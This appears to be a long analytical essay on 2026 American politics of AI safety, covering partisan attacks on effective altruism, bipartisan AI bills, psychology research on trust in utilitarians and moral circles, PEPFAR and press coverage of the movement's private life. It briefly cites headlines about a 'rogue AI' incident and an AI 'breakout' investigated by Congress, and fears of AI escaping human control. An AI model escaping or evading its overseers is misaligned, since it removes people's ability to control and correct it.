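Democratic governors like the jobs and tax revenue the AI industry can bring. Patheos gives the example of Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who has courted data-centre companies and worked with OpenAI on a trial of AI in state government. Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on AI companies' liability, though he later signed the state's 2025 law on advanced AI. These Democrats generally accept some safety and transparency rules, but they don't want to drive the companies away.

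Industry money has sharpened the disagreement. Leading the Future is a super PAC whose donors include Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By September 2026 its Democratic arm had intervened in 15 of the party's primaries, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. Its main rival, Public First Action, supports candidates who favour regulation, but Anthropic is one of its biggest funders. Colin McGlynn of the progressive group Demand Progress Action would rather have neither, but he prefers Public First Action of the two.

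Donors don't always reveal a politician's position on AI. For example, Leading the Future's Democratic arm has endorsed Representative Suhas Subramanyam, and he also co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, the cross-party bill on advanced AI.

The complaint about effective altruism has also come from the Democratic side. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote the RAISE Act, which requires the leading AI companies to publish their safety protocols, and then ran for Congress. In November 2025 Josh Vlasto, the spokesman for Leading the Future and a former adviser to the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, called Bores a tool of the effective altruism movement. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, also quotes Bores's reply that his opponents seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman". Bores lost the primary. Vlasto made his accusation in the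 same month that Sacks published his post about the "Doomer Industrial Complex", so even then Republicans were not the only ones using this argument.

### Progressives, labour and the left's critics

Sanders says "AI oligarchs" are racing to automate away American jobs for profit. He also fears that AI will become smarter than people and escape human control. According to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, he used the September assembly to announce a bill, with Representative Greg Casar, that would permanently ban superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at everything). The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the government had clear safety rules. Sanders wants binding international standards too.

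Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, also spoke, but labour's main concern is jobs. Casar and two other House Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, introduced a bill in August to prevent mass unemployment caused by AI.

Many progressives distrust the people giving the warnings. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said that nobody can really trust what AI billionaires say, but that people should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes Greer calling for strict regulation to address both the harm the companies have already done and future harm. Truthout also criticizes Trump for talking about science-fiction robots and ignoring the use of AI in war and surveillance.

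Some critics on the left think existential risk is a distraction. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group effective altruism with transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. Most of those six other movements look forward to technology transforming or replacing humanity. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build human-level AI to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that supporters of this ambition talk about safety while building systems that concentrate power and hurt marginalised people. They would prefer developers to build systems for specific tasks that others can properly test.

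Gebru and Torres's critique groups together people who want to build superintelligence and people who want to ban it, which is awkward even though many of them come from the same small social world. The argument about distraction is stronger where money or political attention is limited. For example, a senator who spends a year on the risk of extinction from AI may have no time for faulty software that denies people benefits.

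The New Republic objects to effective altruism's moral arithmetic, using the example of a programme that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners find work. If every 600 malaria nets save a child's life, a week's spending could save about eight children at $2 a net, or about three at $5. A strict effective altruist might consider the job programme harmful because it uses money that could save lives. The magazine also charges that this reasoning leads the movement to excuse the very rich, who can promise to do more good later.

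Thibeau thinks effective altruists would sacrifice America to strangers, while The New Republic says they excuse American billionaires. Sankar compares the movement to Marxism-Leninism, which is nearly the opposite of a creed for the rich. But critics on the left and right agree on some points. The New Republic's defence of a local job programme is close to Thibeau's defence of particular loyalties, and both object to putting every good on one scale. The Dossier also accuses the movement of coming close to eugenics, as Gebru and Torres do. Answering the nationalist complaint by emphasising global equality could make that complaint worse, and would still leave the one about billionaires unanswered.

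### How the right responded in September

The right was divided after the attacks of September 2026. More than a dozen Republican members of Congress told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis said the danger was "not a hoax". Senator Kevin Cramer described Trump's stance as the least popular position in America, and Kennedy worried about AI becoming something like an independent species. Representatives Ralph Norman and Jeff Van Drew, who are usually close to Trump, also disagreed with him. Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump, saying Trump had only meant that people would not all be dead in ten years.

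These lawmakers rejected the word "hoax", but none of their reported comments defended effective altruism. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* is unusually direct about the attacks on effective altruism. It calls the movement the White House's "boogeyman", something officials could blame for any doubts about AI. The article urges conservatives to take the risk seriously, since people who want to preserve their institutions and way of life should be wary of sudden change. It also advises them to question a company that warns of disaster while preparing to sell shares.

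Other conservative outlets joined the attacks. The Daily Caller called the movement "The AI Doomsday Cartel", Khaleej Times reported. Many Republicans dismissed the warnings for reasons other than affection for the industry. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans on Capitol Hill who trusted the technology, distrusted the biggest AI companies and thought the talk of apocalypse was a way to make money.

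In September, the parties' leaders were nonetheless moving apart. Barack Obama told Democrats at a fundraiser to put AI at the centre of their agenda, and Trump and Johnson opposed new restrictions. The Los Angeles Times reported on 14 September that the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, was working with Democrats on a bill against catastrophic risks, but within days RedState quoted him complaining that Democrats were holding up the bill and trying to politicise AI. If the leaders keep moving apart, the parties could fight over AI even with a dissenting minority in each. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports a fear that the attacks on effective altruism will destroy the emerging common ground on AI rules.

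### Shared policies or a shared enemy

The populist right and the left agree most about children and data centres. Democratic Senator Chris Murphy says people want protection from AI's abuses, and Toscano has asked the White House to listen to child-safety campaigners. Weigel found that local candidates from both parties had won votes by campaigning against AI or for limits on its growth. Both sides also tend to defend state laws, which is partly why the Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI.

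Progressives and national conservatives who are sceptical of AI both fear job losses, but they don't agree on a remedy. The American Conservative admits that the sceptics' proposals on work are often vague, because the subject is uncomfortable for Republicans. Progressives might want to tax AI companies and pay displaced workers, but some national conservatives regard a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as communism.

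Even if AI safety advocates got everything they wanted on children and electricity bills, dangerous models would be no safer. Keeping teenagers away from a chatbot doesn't prevent it from helping an adult make a pathogen. But there is some agreement on catastrophic risk. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, have a bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI. Representatives Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, want AI systems to have an off switch that a person controls. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that the resignation and warnings in September renewed interest in such bills. People don't need to agree about extinction to support testing, since Hawley supports it but won't say whether AI threatens humanity.

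On the left, Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026) reports praise for Hawley's investigation of OpenAI, along with a warning that it was "only a start".

Sanders and Bannon mostly stop agreeing when it comes to the strongest measures. Sanders wants a ban written into law and binding international rules, and he hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a pause. Bannon wants executive action and says of Chinese AI, "I want to shut it down." An international treaty would need China's consent, which would be hard to get while the United States was expelling Chinese researchers. One sceptic of an alliance with national conservatives doubted that people who want to leave the United Nations would support global control of the computing power used to train AI.

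Another sceptic expected such an alliance to collapse if Trump told his supporters that AI was good. This person thought many of their complaints were only that chatbots disagreed with them politically, and that a more conservative chatbot would satisfy them. Someone who favoured the alliance replied that America had fought the Second World War alongside the Soviet Union. In September Trump strongly defended AI, and Bannon and Hawley did not change their minds. That was a partial test of the sceptic's prediction. A harder test will come if Trump campaigns against Republicans who disagree with him.

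Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that the hearing where Hawley presented his liability plan ended without agreement on what to do next. In mid-September the House had passed a bill on data centres' electricity costs, which did not address catastrophic risk, and then recessed until after the midterms. The podcaster Liron Shapira doubts that data-centre protests and small laws will lead to limits on superintelligence quickly enough, but the Steinhausers think such protests and laws are how people build a coalition large enough to win those limits.

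## How liberals and conservatives judge utilitarian reasoning and concern for strangers

Thibeau, The Dossier and the White House memo all predict that conservatives will recoil from people who weigh every life on the same scale and count foreigners equally with compatriots. Psychologists have tested parts of this prediction, mostly by asking people to judge an imaginary person who faces a moral dilemma. People react very differently to utilitarianism's two parts, but it is much less clear whether those reactions depend on politics.

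### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

For years psychologists studied utilitarian thinking with trolley problems, in which someone can save several people by killing one. The people most willing to kill the one often had psychopathic or antisocial traits, which was odd because utilitarians are supposed to care about everyone. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argued that trolley problems measure only instrumental harm, the willingness to harm some people to help more. They miss impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone's welfare, which the researchers consider the core of utilitarianism. The team built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure both.

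People rate their agreement with each of the scale's nine statements from 1 to 7. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* lists the four about instrumental harm: that it can be right to harm an innocent person to help several others, to use political oppression briefly if nothing else will secure people's happiness, to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds, and to accept innocent deaths as collateral damage if more people survive overall. The other five concern impartial beneficence. One is that a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life in an emergency.

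Researchers average the two sets separately. Suppose a nurse at a mission hospital rates the four harm statements 1, 1, 2 and 1 and the five beneficence statements 6, 7, 5, 6 and 6. She scores 1.25 for instrumental harm and 6 for impartial beneficence. A single average over all nine would be 3.9, which would make her look moderately utilitarian and hide the gap between her two scores.

Kahane and colleagues found that, in the general population, people's scores on impartial beneficence did little to predict their scores on instrumental harm. People with more empathy, more sense of belonging to humanity as a whole and more concern for future generations scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. People with mild psychopathic traits scored higher on instrumental harm. Among moral philosophers, however, the two scores were closely correlated. This may be a problem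 for effective altruism, because philosophers wrote much of the case for it, and what looks to them like one consistent outlook may look to everyone else like a kind idea attached to a frightening one.

Disability activists protested against Peter Singer in Victoria because he defends ending the lives of some severely disabled babies, but the students who had invited him admired his case for giving money away.

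Religious people scored somewhat higher on impartial beneficence, the idea of equal concern for strangers. This matters for American politics because Republicans are on average more religious than Democrats. It is hard to guess which party would accept more instrumental harm. Polls have found Republicans more willing than Democrats to accept the torture of suspected terrorists, but the statement on the scale is about torturing an innocent person.

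### People who would sacrifice one to save five

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested what people think of someone who accepts instrumental harm. They gave 195 Americans, recruited online, a trolley problem in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the only way to stop it is to push a very large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Participants then read two other people's answers. One person said they would push the stranger because saving five lives is better than saving one, while the other said they would not because killing is wrong even when it has good consequences.

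Participants rated the person who refused as much more moral (Cohen's *d* = 1.10) and trustworthy (*d* = 1.07). Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

In a further experiment, 219 people played a trust game with the same two characters. This version used imaginary money. The player starts with 30 cents and may send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the partner decides how much to give back, so sending a lot makes sense only if the partner is honest. Players sent 63% of their money to the partner who refused to push and 40% to the one who would push. They expected to get back 43% from the refuser and 24% from the other partner. Given a choice, 80% preferred to play with the refuser.

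The three researchers favour an explanation based on how people choose partners. Someone who thinks stealing is always wrong seems less likely to steal from a friend than someone who thinks it depends on the consequences. Most participants would not have pushed the stranger, so the researchers also checked whether people simply favoured those who agreed with them. If that were the reason, participants who would have pushed him should have preferred the pusher, but they showed no preference.

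FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this work, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, which succeeded. But *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, which used a wider range of dilemmas, reports that participants' own opinions strongly affected whom they trusted, and that utilitarians tended to favour other utilitarians. (Deontologists think some acts are wrong whatever their results.) The average distrust of utilitarians may therefore depend partly on how many people in the audience would refuse to push.

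The distrust may also be undeserved. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* reports an experiment in which participants expected people who refused to sacrifice one person to be more trustworthy. When those people handled someone else's money, they were no more trustworthy than people who accepted the sacrifice. This does little to help a movement's reputation, since voters judge by whom they expect to be trustworthy.

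### People who help strangers before their family

Effective altruists ask people to send money to strangers, and *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) used dilemmas closer to that request than pushing a man off a bridge. Some participants read about Susan, a grandmother who has won $2,000. She can pay to fix her grandson's car or give the money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets and is one of the charities effective altruists recommend most. Others read about Janet, an engineer who can spend the weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for families hit by a flood.

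Overall, 63% of participants would have helped the relative, rising to 81% when the choice was about money. Yet participants rated the woman who helped strangers as no less moral. The table gives average ratings out of 7 from the 192 people in this experiment.

| Rating | Helped her relative | Helped strangers | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 | 0.02 |
| Trustworthy | 6.02 | 5.60 | 0.37 |
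| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 | 1.61 |
| Warm | 6.27 | 5.28 | 0.81 |
| Good friend | 6.10 | 5.05 | 0.87 |
| Good spouse | 6.09 | 4.90 | 0.97 |
| Good boss | 5.33 | 5.33 | 0.00 |
| Good president | 4.53 | 5.13 | 0.42 |

Participants would rather marry the woman who fixes the car, but they would rather have the woman who helps strangers as president. This makes some sense, because it is corrupt for a president to favour her relatives but cold for a grandmother never to do so. Participants also thought the woman who helped strangers was motivated more by strategy (4.81 against 3.18) but no less by altruism.

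A larger experiment with 953 people gave similar results. This time participants judged someone who had given an opinion about such a case, for example that a woman called Amy should spend $500 on polio vaccines abroad rather than on her grandson's car. People who favoured the strangers still seemed worse friends and spouses than people who favoured the family, with effect sizes of about 0.5, but slightly better presidents (0.26). In a trust game for real money, participants sent almost exactly the same amount to both groups. The same experiment included sacrificial dilemmas, and people who accepted killing one person to save several did worse on nearly every measure, including suitability as president.

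Everett, Faber and colleagues concluded from their four experiments that people who help strangers first are viewed somewhat less favorably in close relationships, but little or no less favorably as political leaders. A senator who hears from an effective altruist is presumably not judging them as a potential spouse or friend. But the memo's phrase about preferring shrimp to families encourages readers to judge effective altruists as relatives, the role in which these participants judged impartial people most harshly.

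Approving of impartiality in a president is also much easier than practising it. Kahane and colleagues note that the median British donor gave £168 a year, whereas the tenth of salary that many effective altruists pledge would have been £2,700 for a median earner. The four most popular causes were children, medical research, animals and hospices, none of which focused on poor countries.

### Leaders in 22 countries

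The largest study of this kind, *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021), had nearly 24,000 participants in 22 countries and used dilemmas that people were debating during the pandemic. It ran in November and December 2020. Three dilemmas involved instrumental harm: whether to relax a lockdown to improve overall wellbeing, whether to give younger patients priority for ventilators, and whether to make everyone carry a tracking device. The other two involved impartial beneficence: whether a leader should keep medicine or protective equipment for the country's own citizens or send it wherever it would do the most good.

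Each participant read what a leader had said about one dilemma, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted that leader in general and on other issues. There were 17,591 usable answers. In dilemmas about instrumental harm, utilitarian leaders, who accepted the harm, averaged 3.35, 1.60 points lower than their opponents' 4.95. In dilemmas about impartial beneficence, utilitarian leaders averaged 4.51, 0.53 points higher than their opponents' 3.98. The same pattern appeared in all 22 countries.

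Participants also chose between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian leader to look after a donation to UNICEF, knowing that the leader they chose could keep some of the money. After a harm dilemma, 28% chose the utilitarian, compared with 60% after a dilemma about sharing with other countries. These figures exclude almost half of the participants, who failed a comprehension question about the task, but including them gave similar results.

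The 60% estimate for impartial leaders fell to 50%, which is no advantage, when the researchers adjusted for each participant's background and own view of the policy. It is therefore safer to say that impartial leaders lost nothing in the vote than that they gained. The penalty for accepting harm remained large after the adjustment, with only 21% choosing the utilitarian.

The main results don't show whether politics changed either effect. Everett and Colombatto recorded participants' political ideology and adjusted for it, but that adjustment doesn't show whether the effects differed between left and right. For example, if impartiality raised trust by 1.00 point on the left and 0.06 on the right, the average would still be 0.53 with equal numbers of each. The United States had one of the largest effects in the voting task, but that figure combines dislike of harm with approval of impartiality,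 so it doesn't show that American conservatives approved of sending medicine abroad. The earlier trolley experiments compared people by their moral opinions rather than their politics.

The real leaders whom Everett and Colombatto mention don't divide neatly along political lines either. Trump and Dan Patrick, the Republican lieutenant governor of Texas, both made utilitarian arguments about harm. Trump argued against lockdowns on the grounds that the cure must not be worse than the problem, and Patrick suggested that older Americans might risk their lives for their grandchildren's economic future. Trump also bought up the world's supply of the drug remdesivir for Americans, while Boris Johnson, a Conservative prime minister, insisted on helping the poorest countries. On both questions, Trump took the side that the study's participants trusted less on average, yet more than 70 million Americans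 had just voted for him. The leaders in the experiment were anonymous and had no party, and a real leader's party may well outweigh everything else about them.

The results suggest that a reputation for accepting harm hurts effective altruists, while a reputation for impartiality does not, at least in a public role. The movement's principles do not include instrumental harm, but most members are consequentialists, and Bankman-Fried's fraud gave critics a real case to cite instead of a thought experiment. Sankar's comparison with Marxism-Leninism works in the same way, because it evokes people who would hurt others today for a future only they can see.

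### The hundred moral units

The evidence about politics is better on the question of whom people care about. *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies comparing liberals with conservatives. Most of the results are correlations (*r*), which range from −1 to 1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other.

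Liberals and conservatives differed greatly in their concern for the nation and the world but very little in their love of family. Among some 13,000 visitors to a research website, conservatism correlated at 0.46 with the importance of national security and at −0.41 with values such as world peace and equality. Equality is also a political slogan, so part of the second correlation may only reflect liberals' preference for liberal language. Among about 14,000 visitors, conservatism correlated at 0.28 with identifying with one's country and at −0.34 with identifying with all humanity. It correlated at just 0.065 with love of family, which is 0.4% of the variation, so liberals love their families about as much as conservatives do. The website's visitors were self-selected, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by at least five to one, but a nationally representative American survey showed the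 same general pattern.

Waytz and colleagues also asked 4,428 people which of two boxes of moving dots they preferred. Conservatives were somewhat more likely to choose dots that held a fixed shape (*r* = 0.20). The researchers think this shows that the difference between liberals and conservatives is more basic than their policy views. But they designed the task for another purpose, and a preference for dots in a fixed shape is very different from an opinion on foreign aid.

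The best-known study was much smaller, with 131 American participants, of whom 64 were liberals and 36 conservatives. Each divided 100 "moral units", a kind of currency for generosity and empathy, among 16 groups. The groups ranged from immediate family through friends, the nation and everyone on earth to animals, plants, rocks and "all things in existence". They did not overlap, so giving units to all people in the country gave none to family. The more conservative people were, the larger the share they gave to humans (*r* = 0.32, accounting for about 10% of the variation).

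Because a fixed budget forces people to take from one group to give to another, Waytz and colleagues ran a version in which 263 people could hand out as many units as they liked. The correlation between conservatism and the share given to humans fell to 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The total number of units did not differ by politics, and the researchers concluded that liberals and conservatives have the same amount of concern but distribute it differently. However, the totals ranged from 10 to 10<sup>53</sup>, and a few enormous answers can outweigh all the others.

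The list of groups also affects the shares. Seven of the 16 groups were not human, so someone who couldn't decide and spread the units evenly would give 44% to animals, plants and objects without believing that rocks matter nearly as much as people.

The liberals were not impartial in an effective altruist's sense either. If one of them gave 5 units to an immediate family of five and 20 units to 8 billion strangers, each relative would get one unit and each stranger would get one 400-millionth of a unit. That person would give more to strangers as a group, but far less to each stranger than to each relative.

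The heatmap that people share online comes from a separate question in the 131-person study, which asked participants to click on the ring that best represented the extent of their moral circle. In this small sample, liberals' clicks clustered towards the outside and conservatives' nearer the centre. A click marks the outer limit of someone's concern, and a person whose concern reaches all living things presumably still includes the family inside that ring. The picture therefore doesn't show that liberals care more about strangers, or rocks, than about their own children, though people often post it as proof of this. The published caption, which calls it a map of the "highest moral allocation", has probably added to the confusion. The brightest colour stands for 20 on the liberal map and 12 on the conservative one, so the colours can't be compared directly, though this difference roughly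 offsets the larger number of liberals.

Some of the difference may depend on which strangers people have in mind. Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, varied the group that a moral act affected in two experiments with 958 people. Conservatives cared more than liberals about loyalty, authority and sanctity even when the group was politically moderate. But both sides applied their moral values more strongly when the act affected their own camp. A conservative who cares little about "all humans everywhere" might care a good deal about persecuted Christians in Nigeria.

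Waytz and colleagues left libertarians out of their analyses, which matters here because libertarians outnumber conservatives among effective altruists.

### The case for ordered duties

In January 2025 JD Vance told Fox News that a person should love family first, then neighbours, then the community, then fellow citizens, and only then prioritise the rest of the world. He called this a very Christian idea and accused the far left of reversing it. When Rory Stewart, a former British Conservative minister, objected, Vance told him to google "ordo amoris", Latin for "order of love", and asked whether anyone thinks they owe a stranger thousands of miles away what they owe their own children.

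Augustine wrote that everyone deserves equal love, but because nobody can help everyone, people should look after those whom time, place or circumstance has brought close to them, as if by lot. Thomas Aquinas discussed the order of love at length in the thirteenth century and held that people should normally do most for those closest to them.

A good modern defence of favouring family and fellow citizens starts from the fact that people acquire duties through what they do and share, so it doesn't need to claim that foreigners matter less. Parents brought their child into the world, and the child depends on them. Citizens pay taxes to a government, obey its laws and may have to fight for it, so it owes them something it doesn't owe people who do none of this. Closeness also brings knowledge and accountability. A mother knows what her son needs. Voters can remove a government that neglects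 them, but a villager abroad can do nothing about an American agency that wastes money on a useless well.

The strongest part of the case is that even an impartial person should want most people to be partial. If everyone had the same vague duty to every child on earth, no child could count on anyone in particular. It works far better to make two specific adults responsible for each child. In 1988 the philosopher Robert Goodin defended duties to compatriots in the same way, as a method of dividing up duties that everyone has to everyone. Nationalists may like his other conclusion less, that when a state can't or won't protect its people, the duty falls on everyone else.

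Critics of pure impartiality also say that nobody lives by it. An economist who is sympathetic to effective altruism argues that if aliens invaded to enslave humanity and take its resources, hardly anyone would stop to calculate whether the aliens would enjoy the planet more. He concludes that some partiality is inescapable, but he also thinks nearly all individuals and governments are currently far too partial, so in practice the effective altruists are right. One reply is that people would fight the aliens because slavery is wrong no matter who is enslaved, a reason that doesn't depend on loyalty to their own species.

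Everett, Faber and colleagues mention Mrs Jellyby, the "telescopic philanthropist" in Dickens's *Bleak House*, who neglects her own children while devoting herself to a settlement in Africa. Readers have disliked her since 1853, and the ratings of Susan and Janet suggest that people today would dislike her too.

In a February 2025 letter to American bishops about mass deportations, Pope Francis answered Vance without naming him. He wrote that "Christian love is not a concentric expansion of interests". He said people discover the true order of love by meditating on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded man from a hostile people. Robert Prevost, who became Pope Leo XIV that May, had shared an article whose headline said Vance was wrong.

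Neither Vance nor Francis thinks parents must treat all the world's children alike. They disagree more about whether closeness to some people excuses neglecting others. Francis denies that a person can start with those closest to him and stop helping whenever time or sympathy runs out. Aquinas also poses a problem for Vance, since he says a person should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before his own father, if the father's need is less urgent. But the parable of the Good Samaritan does not fully support effective altruists either. The wounded man was lying beside the road the Samaritan was travelling, much as Singer's drowning child is in a pond the reader is walking past. It takes a further argument to show that someone the traveller will never meet has the same claim to help, and defenders of ordered duties reject that argument.

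Private donors can avoid most of this quarrel because effective altruism's principles apply only to what they set aside for altruism. It is harder for governments to avoid because they spend taxpayers' money, and a voter may reasonably think that charity to foreigners should be voluntary.

### HIV treatment abroad

The largest American programme to help strangers abroad in recent decades is PEPFAR, which pays for HIV treatment and prevention, mainly in Africa. President George W. Bush, a Republican, proposed it in January 2003 with strong support from religious conservatives. The House passed the law authorising it that May by 375 votes to 41. The State Department credits the programme with saving about 25 million lives.

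Evangelicals had helped win conservative support for fighting AIDS abroad. Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina, one of the least cosmopolitan members of the Senate, had long complained that foreign aid disappeared down ratholes. Franklin Graham, the evangelist who runs the relief organisation Samaritan's Purse, lobbied him, and in 2002 Helms wrote that he was ashamed of having done so little about AIDS and asked for $500 million to stop mothers from passing the virus to their babies.

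PEPFAR shows that conservatives will pay to save foreigners when they hear the case through their own faith and leaders. This fits the finding that religious people score higher on impartial beneficence, and it counts heavily against reading the moral-circle studies as proof that the right doesn't care about strangers. PEPFAR also resembled effective altruism in some ways. It paid for pills that demonstrably kept people alive, and its supporters counted the lives saved.

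Their support had conditions, however. The original law reserved a third of the prevention money for programmes promoting abstinence until marriage. In 2023 abortion opponents blocked a five-year renewal, claiming that some of the money helped groups that promote abortion. Trump froze nearly all foreign aid in January 2025, and clinics closed or ran short even though the administration soon exempted life-saving HIV treatment. But when the White House asked Congress that summer to cancel $400 million of the programme's money, Republican senators objected and the leadership dropped the cut. Congress approved the rest of the $9 billion package of cuts, most of which also fell on foreign aid.

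### What a direct test would need

Almost none of these experiments concerns effective altruism. The one about the malaria charity comes closest, but participants judged a grandmother who donated, and she wasn't presented as part of a movement. None of the experiments described here is about AI policy. The compulsory tracking devices in the 22-country study are perhaps the closest, since some proposals for controlling AI would also have governments monitor people or companies to prevent a disaster. But a pandemic in progress is different from a catastrophe that many people doubt will happen. The experiments also don't address whether the case for AI safety needs any of these moral premises.

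In a direct test, equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would read about a spokesperson who supports a particular bill, such as one requiring safety tests for advanced AI. Each participant would see one of three randomly assigned reasons for supporting it: the bill protects American families, it protects everyone on earth equally, or it is worth harming some people to save more. Half of each group would also learn that the spokesperson is an effective altruist. Participants would then rate the spokesperson and the bill, and perhaps get the chance to write to their representative, which takes more effort than giving a rating.

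The impartial argument is partisan to the extent that it changes Republicans' and Democrats' trust by different amounts. Suppose Republicans' trust falls from 4.8 to 4.0 when the stated reason changes from American families to everyone on earth, while Democrats' trust rises from 4.5 to 4.7. The changes are −0.8 and +0.2, so the parties' reactions differ by a full point. If trust instead fell by 0.8 in both parties, the argument would be unpopular but not partisan, and effective altruists would have a different problem from the one their conservative critics describe. The label "effective altruist" needs the same comparison, because Republicans might accept the argument and still reject anyone called an effective altruist.

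Such a test needs many participants, because estimating a difference between differences as precisely as a simple difference takes about four times as many people. This is one reason experiments with 200 people rarely estimate one. Nobody seems to have published this exact experiment. A partial version would take little work, since Everett and Colombatto already have thousands of trust ratings for leaders who did or did not put their own citizens first, along with the raters' political ideology.

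## Openness about private life, and how many people know the movement

Participants in the trolley experiments knew nothing about the people they judged except one moral choice. Newspaper readers have also learned that some effective altruists have several partners, take drugs, don't believe in God or live with their colleagues. This could affect who is willing to listen to the movement about AI, though it doesn't make any AI system more or less dangerous.

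### The coverage of 2022 and 2023

Private life became part of the movement's national reputation when FTX collapsed. In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that about ten people had run Bankman-Fried's companies from a shared penthouse in the Bahamas, and that many of them had dated one another. Reporters also found a 2019 tweet in which Bankman-Fried recommended taking stimulants on waking and sleeping pills at night. He replied that FTX's parties had involved board games and very little beer. The household was a fair subject for reporters because some of its members controlled both the exchange and the trading firm that took its customers' money.

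In February 2023 Time published accounts from seven women who described sexual harassment, coercion or assault within effective altruism. Some said men had pressed them to join polyamorous relationships. The New Atlantis article *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* lists the Time report alongside polyamory, group houses and a £15 million manor near Oxford, and says it is hard not to think "cult".

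Harassment is a separate issue from polyamory, and many harassers are monogamous. But when the same few hundred people hire, fund, house and date one another, someone may have to complain about a person who controls their housing or their next grant. Voters could reasonably care about that even if they don't mind polyamory.

### What critics meant by "cult"

Critics called effective altruism a cult throughout 2026, though most were attacking its beliefs. In February, Orlowski (2026) objected in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* to the "ultra-utilitarian" ideas he saw in Anthropic's written principles for Claude. In The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a technology reporter called the movement "cultish" for putting the global good above individual people and communities. The Dossier wrote of a "secular cult" that attracts science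 undergraduates. From the left, Torres (2026) called effective altruism "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* and began the case against it with Bankman-Fried.

A few critics wrote about how people in the movement live. In *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, Gyges (2026) claims that the field hides its origins in order to be taken seriously, and concludes that "these people shouldn't make policy". Malone News' *The Tech Boys’ New Religions* treats shared housing and the rejection of religion as background to the violent Zizian group. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) argues that the community's history, including what he calls abusive experiments, matters because its alumni now want the public to trust them on AI.

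The word "degenerate" is harder to trace. A conservative effective altruist who followed the September campaign on X reported that influencers were repeating the phrase "degenerate cult", but this is a secondhand summary of many posts. The same person thought a suburban family in Arizona or Ohio would find almost everything about the movement bizarre, and listed utilitarianism and open borders before unconventional relationships.

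Curi and Caputo also report no objections about polyamory or drugs from the memo against effective altruism. Someone compiling an attack file for Trump would presumably have included those subjects if they had seemed likely to work. However, a senior official told Curi and Caputo that colleagues had advised against a meeting between Trump and Amodei because "Dario's a little too weird". The official didn't explain what was weird about him.

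In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) argues that the problem is strange ideas combined with a lack of relevant experience. Greenwood, who writes about drones, imagines a country that ignores its aviation engineers and pays new graduates to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The comparison works only if losing control of AI is about as unlikely as that scenario.

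Supporters find the word "cult" silly. Adelstein, quoted by Fortune (2025), said a cult dedicated to saving 50,000 lives a year "would be some cult". Effective altruism also has no leader or official spokesperson. In an AFP interview carried by Khaleej Times, Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, said this was a good thing even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

### Polyamory, atheism and trust

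Most Americans don't approve of polyamory. In April 2023 the Pew Research Center asked about open marriages, in which both spouses agree they can date or have sex with other people. Half of adults called them unacceptable and a third called them acceptable. Democrats and younger people were more tolerant, but opinion can't split neatly by party. About half of adults lean Democratic, so even if everyone who approved were a Democrat, around a third of Democrats would not approve. Gallup asks about polygamy, defined as "when a married person has more than one spouse at the same time". The share calling it morally acceptable rose from 7% in 2003 to 23% in 2022.

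Whether people practice polyamory doesn't seem to depend on their party either. *Desire, Familiarity, and Engagement in Polyamory* (Moors et al., 2021) surveyed 3,438 single Americans and found that about one in nine had tried it, with no difference by political affiliation. Among those who weren't interested in it themselves, only one in seven said they respected people who practiced it.

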